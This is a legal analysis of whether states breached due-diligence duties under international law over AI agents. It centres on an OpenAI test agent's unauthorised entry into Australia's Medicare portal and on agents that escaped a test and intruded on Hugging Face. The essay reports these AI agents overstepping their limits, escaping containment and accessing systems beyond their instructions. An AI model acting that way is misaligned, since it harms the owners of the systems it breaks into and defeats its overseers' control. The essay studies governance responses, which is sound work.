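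Security is a harder problem, because a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights and every government office that holds one is another place to attack. In May, journalists asked the Commission how it would protect any access it received, and its spokesman gave no details. The implementing act requires outside experts to follow security protocols. Testing on the developer's premises would be safer, because the weights would not need to leave the building. The power to switch off logging complicates this, because the records that would show the developer the test questions would also help investigators trace a leak.

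A company may also object to supplying evidence that could be used to fine it. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in Orkem v. Commission (1989), a competition case, that the Commission may compel a company to provide documents and facts that help prove an infringement, but not answers that amount to admitting one. In the United States, corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, though individual employees do. An engineer might refuse to testify about a failed test, but her employer would still have to produce the logs.

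Companies may stay quiet if they fear punishment. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further with a safe harbour like those in aviation. The US scheme waives some penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar limit would suit AI, since otherwise a developer could run a reckless test and avoid penalties by reporting it promptly.

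Finally, reports are of little use if nobody has time to read them. Pisonero Hernández wrote in Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026, and AP reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. Benifei still considers the office far too small. The number of reports may be manageable, because there are few frontier developers. If five companies each reported 20 near misses a month, that would be 1,200 a year, or 30 for each of the 40 safety staff. They could read them all but investigate only a few. A standard form helps them choose which to investigate. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records that the Commission published one for serious incidents in November 2025.

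### After a report arrives

A state that has received a report can no longer use the common defence that it did not know what the report contained, and the report's date shows how long it has known. Suppose a developer tells California's Office of Emergency Services on 3 March that its AI agents have twice escaped from a test, and in May they escape again and disable a bank in Brazil. Under international law the office is an organ of the United States, so the United States could not plead that California never told the federal government. It would have to explain what it did in those two months. The report would not prove that the United States could have prevented the third escape.

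In Europe, the AI Office belongs to the EU and not to any one country, so a report to Brussels does not automatically give France knowledge of its contents. Article 55 also requires developers to inform national authorities "as appropriate", and a member state that receives such a report has actual knowledge. Under Article 78(5), the Commission can pass confidential information to regulators outside the EU if suitable confidentiality arrangements exist, so an American company's report to Brussels could put the United States on notice.

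Even a vague report gives officials reason to ask questions. If an official reads that "an agent accessed an external system" but has no legal power to ask which system, the state is ignorant partly because its own legislature did not grant that power. The Alabama tribunal rejected a similar excuse when Britain pointed to the weakness of its own laws.

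## Judging whether a state has done enough

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing entered a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Nobody was hurt, and the agent apparently saw no patient's records. The incident is still useful for judging states because the developer, its home state and the victim are all known, and much of the timeline is public. No court has ruled on whether a state broke international law by failing to regulate a frontier AI developer, so any judgment must rely on older cases about other dangers.

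### Five questions

Anyone who claims that a state did too little about a private developer has to answer five questions:

1. Does a duty apply? The claimant needs a rule that binds this state, covers this kind of harm and protects the claimant.
2. What did the state know, and when? This includes what it ought to have found out.
3. What could it have done? This includes using powers that its legislature could have granted in time.
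4. What did it do? Rules count, but so do inspections, warnings and enforcement.
5. Did the failure matter? The claimant may have to show that better conduct would have prevented or reduced the harm.

The second question comes before the third because a state's options depend on when it learns of a danger. With two years' notice it can pass a statute, but if it finds out on the day, it can only make phone calls.

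On the fourth question, courts leave states a good deal of freedom. In its climate opinion, which the United Nations published in August 2025, the International Court of Justice said that states may choose how to cooperate, as long as they act in good faith and with due diligence, but that they do not have "unfettered discretion" over the content of their climate plans. By analogy, the United States could choose audits over licences for AI developers, but not a measure with no prospect of reducing the danger, such as a chatbot-labelling rule to deal with escaped AI agents.

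### Breach, damage and remedies

The climate opinion confirms that a state can be responsible without having caused harm, unless its duty is only to prevent a particular event (para. 433). Causation matters when the injured state wants reparation, because it must then show damage and a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and that damage (para. 436).

The Court rejected some governments' argument that causation was impossible to prove for climate change, and others' argument that the Court should presume it. According to a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, a claimant has to connect a weather event to climate change, and then connect the damage to a particular state's conduct. For AI, the first step may be easier, because computer logs can show which agent broke into which system. The second step is harder, because the claimant has to show what a reasonable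 government would have required, and that the company would have stopped the agent if it had complied.

The remedies vary with what the claimant can prove:

- A state in breach still has to perform its duty. A court with jurisdiction could order it to adopt the missing rules.
- It must end a continuing breach, and may have to guarantee that the breach will not recur. Neither requires proof of harm.
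- If it caused damage, it must restore the earlier situation or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. A court that cannot establish the exact loss may exceptionally award a lump sum.
- It may also owe an apology or an acknowledgment. A judgment declaring that it acted unlawfully can be enough.

For a country that has suffered little damage, an order to make rules or a guarantee against repetition may be worth more than money.

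### Who could bring a claim, and where

Australia could claim as the injured state, but other countries would have difficulty joining in. The Court held that duties to protect the climate are owed to all states, so any state may demand that another stop a breach and make reparation to the victims. But it based this on a common interest in the atmosphere and the high seas, and an Australian government server is not a shared resource of that kind. An AI system that nobody could contain might threaten every country, which would make the argument for a duty owed to all states much stronger, though no court has accepted that argument.

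The bigger obstacle is finding a court with jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have consented. In 1985, after Nicaragua had sued it, the United States announced that it would no longer accept the Court's jurisdiction in general. Australia still accepts it, with exceptions, but that is not enough for a case against the United States. The United States could agree to submit this one dispute, as it and Canada did over the Trail smelter, or a treaty might give the Court jurisdiction, but neither seems likely.

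The UN General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on AI, and it would not need American consent. The opinion would not be binding, but it could settle some of the disagreement about the law. Failing that, Australia could protest, negotiate or take countermeasures (proportionate responses that would otherwise be unlawful).

An Australian patient has different options. She could complain about Australia to the UN's Human Rights Committee after trying the Australian courts, but the committee's findings do not bind a state as a court judgment does. She could not complain about the United States, which has not joined the procedure. She could also sue OpenAI if she had suffered a loss. HSF Kramer, writing about the Hugging Face break-in, thinks ordinary negligence principles can deal with such claims, because an AI agent is not a legal person and any liability must lie with the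 people and organisations around it. Criminal law fits less well, because the main British offence of unauthorised access requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

### What happened at Medicare

The best record is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* goes through them day by day. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, run by the agency Services Australia. It retrieved public and non-public files there.

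Sources differ by a day on some dates, mainly because of time zones. The break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in California. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, while the tabled documents show the company had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time. The public heard of it on 24 September, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

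The timeline includes the Hugging Face intrusion because it changed what a government could foresee.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | TechRadar |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by unidentified AI agents and says it has told law enforcement | HSF Kramer |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own and had escaped a test | HSF Kramer |
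| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the Medicare incident | Information Age |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | Information Age |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | Information Age |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | Information Age |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | Information Age |
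| 24 September | Australia announces the breach | Cyprus Mail |

OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the break-in and another four to report it. It attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

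### The case against the United States

OpenAI is an American company, and its agent was not acting for the US government. The complaint against the United States is that it let a company under its authority test agents with access to the internet, without requiring the company to contain them, monitor them or warn anyone they harmed.

The claim is strong on capacity, because six days before the break-in the export controls on Anthropic's models had shown how quickly Washington could stop a developer.

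The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, is the best evidence of what the government knew. It acknowledged that advanced AI brings new national security concerns and directed the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". So more than two weeks before an AI agent did this kind of thing to Australia, the government knew it was possible.

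No federal law required OpenAI to control its internal agents or report what they did, and California's narrow definition of a reportable incident almost certainly did not cover this break-in.

The complaint becomes more specific after 21 July, because the US government then knew from OpenAI's announcement that the company had failed to contain its agents and had learned of the attack only after the victim disclosed it. A reasonable official would have asked whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. OpenAI did check, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. But no public record shows that the government ordered the search or set a deadline for telling foreign victims, and OpenAI emailed Australia 51 days after its announcement.

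### The case for the United States

The United States' first defence is that no duty applied, since it has never accepted a general duty of due diligence for harm done through computers. Australia would have to rely on the broader rule in Corfu Channel and argue that an intrusion into a government's computers violates its sovereignty. This argument is respectable, but states disagree about which intrusions violate sovereignty, and a private company's agent carried out this one.

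The United States could also argue that the harm was too slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The portal held aggregate statistics for researchers, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. But the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The limited damage would probably defeat a claim that the United States had failed to prevent significant harm on 18 June. A claim about inadequate rules would be harder to defeat this way, because the duty in the climate opinion arises from a risk of significant harm, even before any occurs. An agent that gets past one government's blocks to answer a question about spending might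 get past another's and damage something important.

Lack of knowledge is a better defence for June. OpenAI itself did not know what its agent had done, and the executive order shows concern about criminals who use AI, not about a developer's own agents exceeding their instructions. A claimant could cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on the RubyGems software library in May, but would have to show that US officials knew whose agents they were.

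An inspector probably could not have found the break-in itself. OpenAI came across it in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and has said that its search for such incidents covers some 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. No regulator has the means to do that. But an inspector could have asked in spring whether anybody at OpenAI watched its agents' internet activity in real time. An honest answer would have been worrying, since the company took eight weeks to notice this intrusion.

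Finally, the United States could compare itself with other careful governments. In June, none of them was effectively supervising what developers' agents did in internal tests. Even the European Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August. A standard of reasonable effort does not normally require a state to act before all others, although the home state of most leading developers has more reason to do so.

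### June and September compared

The table applies the test to the United States on the day of the break-in, in June, and on the day OpenAI reported it, in September. The complaint for June is that the United States did not prevent the intrusion, and for September that it did not respond to a known problem or make sure victims heard about it.

| Question | 18 June | 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| Does a duty apply? | Disputed, and the harm was slight | Still disputed, but Corfu Channel supports a duty to warn of known dangers |
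| What did the state know? | AI agents can break into computers | One company's agents had escaped a test and attacked an outsider |
| What could it have done? | Require developers to contain and monitor agents, if it had started months earlier | Tell OpenAI to search its records and warn victims promptly |
| What did it do? | Began designing a voluntary scheme for testing models before release | Met developers; no public demand that OpenAI warn foreign victims |
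| Did the failure matter? | Uncertain, since the agent might have got past required controls too | Australia could have closed the portal about four weeks sooner |
| How strong is the claim? | Weak | Moderate, but for a declaration and not for money |

Most of the change comes from the second row. The government's legal powers and budget were much the same in September as in June, but it now had notice that one company's controls had failed, which made it reasonable to expect cheap, immediate steps.

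However, nothing public shows that US officials knew about the Medicare break-in before Australia did. Albania could have warned the British ships because it knew where the mines were. To warn Australia, the United States would first have had to get the information from OpenAI, so the claim depends on a duty to ask. The Hugging Face incident is a good basis for such a duty, because it would have been odd to assume that the escape the victim happened to catch was the only one.

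Australia would get little compensation even if it won. The only loss it has reported from the four-week delay is the cost of its own investigation, which it would have had to carry out whenever the warning came.

Suppose that the break-in itself had happened on 10 September, and that the agent had stopped hospital payments across Australia for a week. The United States would have had seven weeks' notice that OpenAI could not reliably contain its agents. That is little time to pass a statute, but enough to issue an order keeping such tests off the internet until someone had checked the controls. The harm would clearly be significant, and Australia would have losses to claim for. The United States could still deny that the duty exists, but it would struggle to argue that it lacked the knowledge or means to act.

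### What Australia owed its own people

Australia is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy as well as life. It therefore owes people in Australia some protection from companies that might expose their medical data, wherever those companies are. It must also protect the data its own agencies hold, which doesn't require influence over foreign companies.

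It had plenty of general warnings before June:

- After an eight-month inquiry, a Senate committee recommended an AI law that would treat general-purpose models as high-risk, as TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reported. Developers would have faced stricter testing and transparency requirements.
- In August 2025, a study drawing on 64 experts found that no Australian regulator was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) is the press release for the study, so its tone is not neutral, but the government had asked for this kind of analysis.
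- The national audit office criticised Services Australia's handling of privacy. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the agency had no organisation-wide plan for privacy risks, and between 2019 and 2025 it processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches within the required time.

The government nevertheless decided to rely on existing law. Its national AI plan dropped earlier proposals for mandatory guardrails and created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. This was a defensible choice of means at the time. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed it as a way to look for gaps in the law before filling them. But by June 2026 there was an obvious gap, because companies could decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about break-ins by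 their agents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report, points out.

In June, Australia had general notice that it did not fully use, but it had no practical way of knowing about an internal test in California. A reporting law would not have stopped the agent, though Australia might have learned of the incident in August if OpenAI had complied. The criticism of the portal is more serious. The portal was a dated system on the government's own network, its defences failed, and nobody noticed the intrusion for almost three months. Australia did not need new AI legislation to fix these problems.

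Even so, a patient would probably lose a human rights complaint about June. The audit concerned personal information, and this portal did not hold patients' records. If her own privacy was not affected, she would have trouble showing that she was a victim.

The government's position was different once the email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Services Australia could have known of the problem from then, and knew once staff read the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness four days later, over a weekend, and took the portal down that evening. This was reasonable for an incident they rated as low in impact, but would have been slow if patients' records had been exposed. The nine-day delay before the AI Safety Institute heard is harder to defend, because the institute was the only public body set up to understand such agents.

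OpenAI contributed to the delay by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Marles had met Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, in California about a week before the email. OpenAI knew about the breach at the time but did not formally tell the government.

On 10 November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It plans a regulator that can test models and impose penalties, and it will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent a model from causing serious harm. The review also recommended compulsory reporting within a fixed time, with some protection for companies that report promptly. The legislation is due in 2027. Accepting these measures shows that the government considers them feasible, which will matter if it fails to adopt them and another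 agent gets in. It does not prove that Australia broke the law by not having them sooner, since people often see the right precaution only after an accident.

The same report describes the agent as having broken no current Australian law, but no prosecutor or judge had tested this. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Whether voluntary measures are enough

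The United States has relied mainly on cooperation with developers. International law does not rule this out, because states may choose how to meet their obligations. But Pulp Mills established that due diligence includes having rules and enforcing them. A voluntary scheme is therefore more likely to satisfy the duty if it covers the dangerous activity, includes the relevant companies and has consequences for those that break their commitments.

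The June executive order does poorly on the first point. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The review comes before a release, whatever its length, but the Medicare agent was internal. The framework also covers only models that pass a classified threshold for cyber capabilities. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", so a model below the threshold might have been able to carry it out.

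The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Its defensive measures, such as a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, are useful but mainly protect American systems.

Officials had until 1 August to design the framework. Three days after that deadline, they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the rules were not public. Keeping the test questions secret may be sensible, but keeping the rules secret makes the scheme poor evidence of diligence, because another government can't tell whether those rules would have protected it.

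The White House accord of 29 September is closer to the problem. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with the president, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the four commitments. Each company promised to:

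1. run internal controls on its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

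The first commitment describes what went wrong at Medicare and Hugging Face better than California's statute does, and it applies during training as well as after release. A company that kept it would have had to watch its test agents. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments mentions telling a government or a victim, so Australia would not have learned any sooner even if the company had complied fully.

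The accord also does not name a common auditor or testing method for the audits, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet and develop standards. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) saw a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter accreditation could bring her business, but her question is fair because a developer that picks and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

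The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified support. It thinks audits chosen by the companies can find faults before anyone is harmed, without the rigidity of government licensing. It also argues that public promises can be enforced indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that breaks them. Courts might eventually treat the commitments as the standard of care for the whole industry.

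Cato's reservations are just as relevant. A new developer that never signed the accord would have made no commitments under it. Nobody has said which agency decides whether controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, or what the penalties are. Cato worries that this vagueness gives the executive too much power over companies. For a foreign government, it raises the opposite concern, that Washington could do nothing and still comply with the accord.

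The FTC, at least, is an enforcement agency. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The New York Post had reported that the investigation was months old. If so, it began before OpenAI wrote to Australia, and the United States could cite it as evidence that the government had acted that summer. However, the agency had not said whether any company had broken the law or what might follow (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

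The FTC's main power is over unfair or deceptive practices. Since 2006 its statute has allowed it to act on some conduct in the United States that injures people abroad. It could probably pursue a developer that promised to contain its agents and did not, but using consumer protection law to protect a foreign ministry's server would be a stretch. The FTC also usually acts after a practice has caused or threatened harm, and it cannot approve a dangerous test in advance.

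Voluntary measures could therefore meet part of the duty, especially while a government is still learning what rules work. But they would probably not be enough on their own for a home state that knows its developers' agents have attacked outsiders. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If the next break-in does serious damage and Congress has still not codified them, the claimant can use the president's signature on the accord as evidence that the United States knew which controls were needed.
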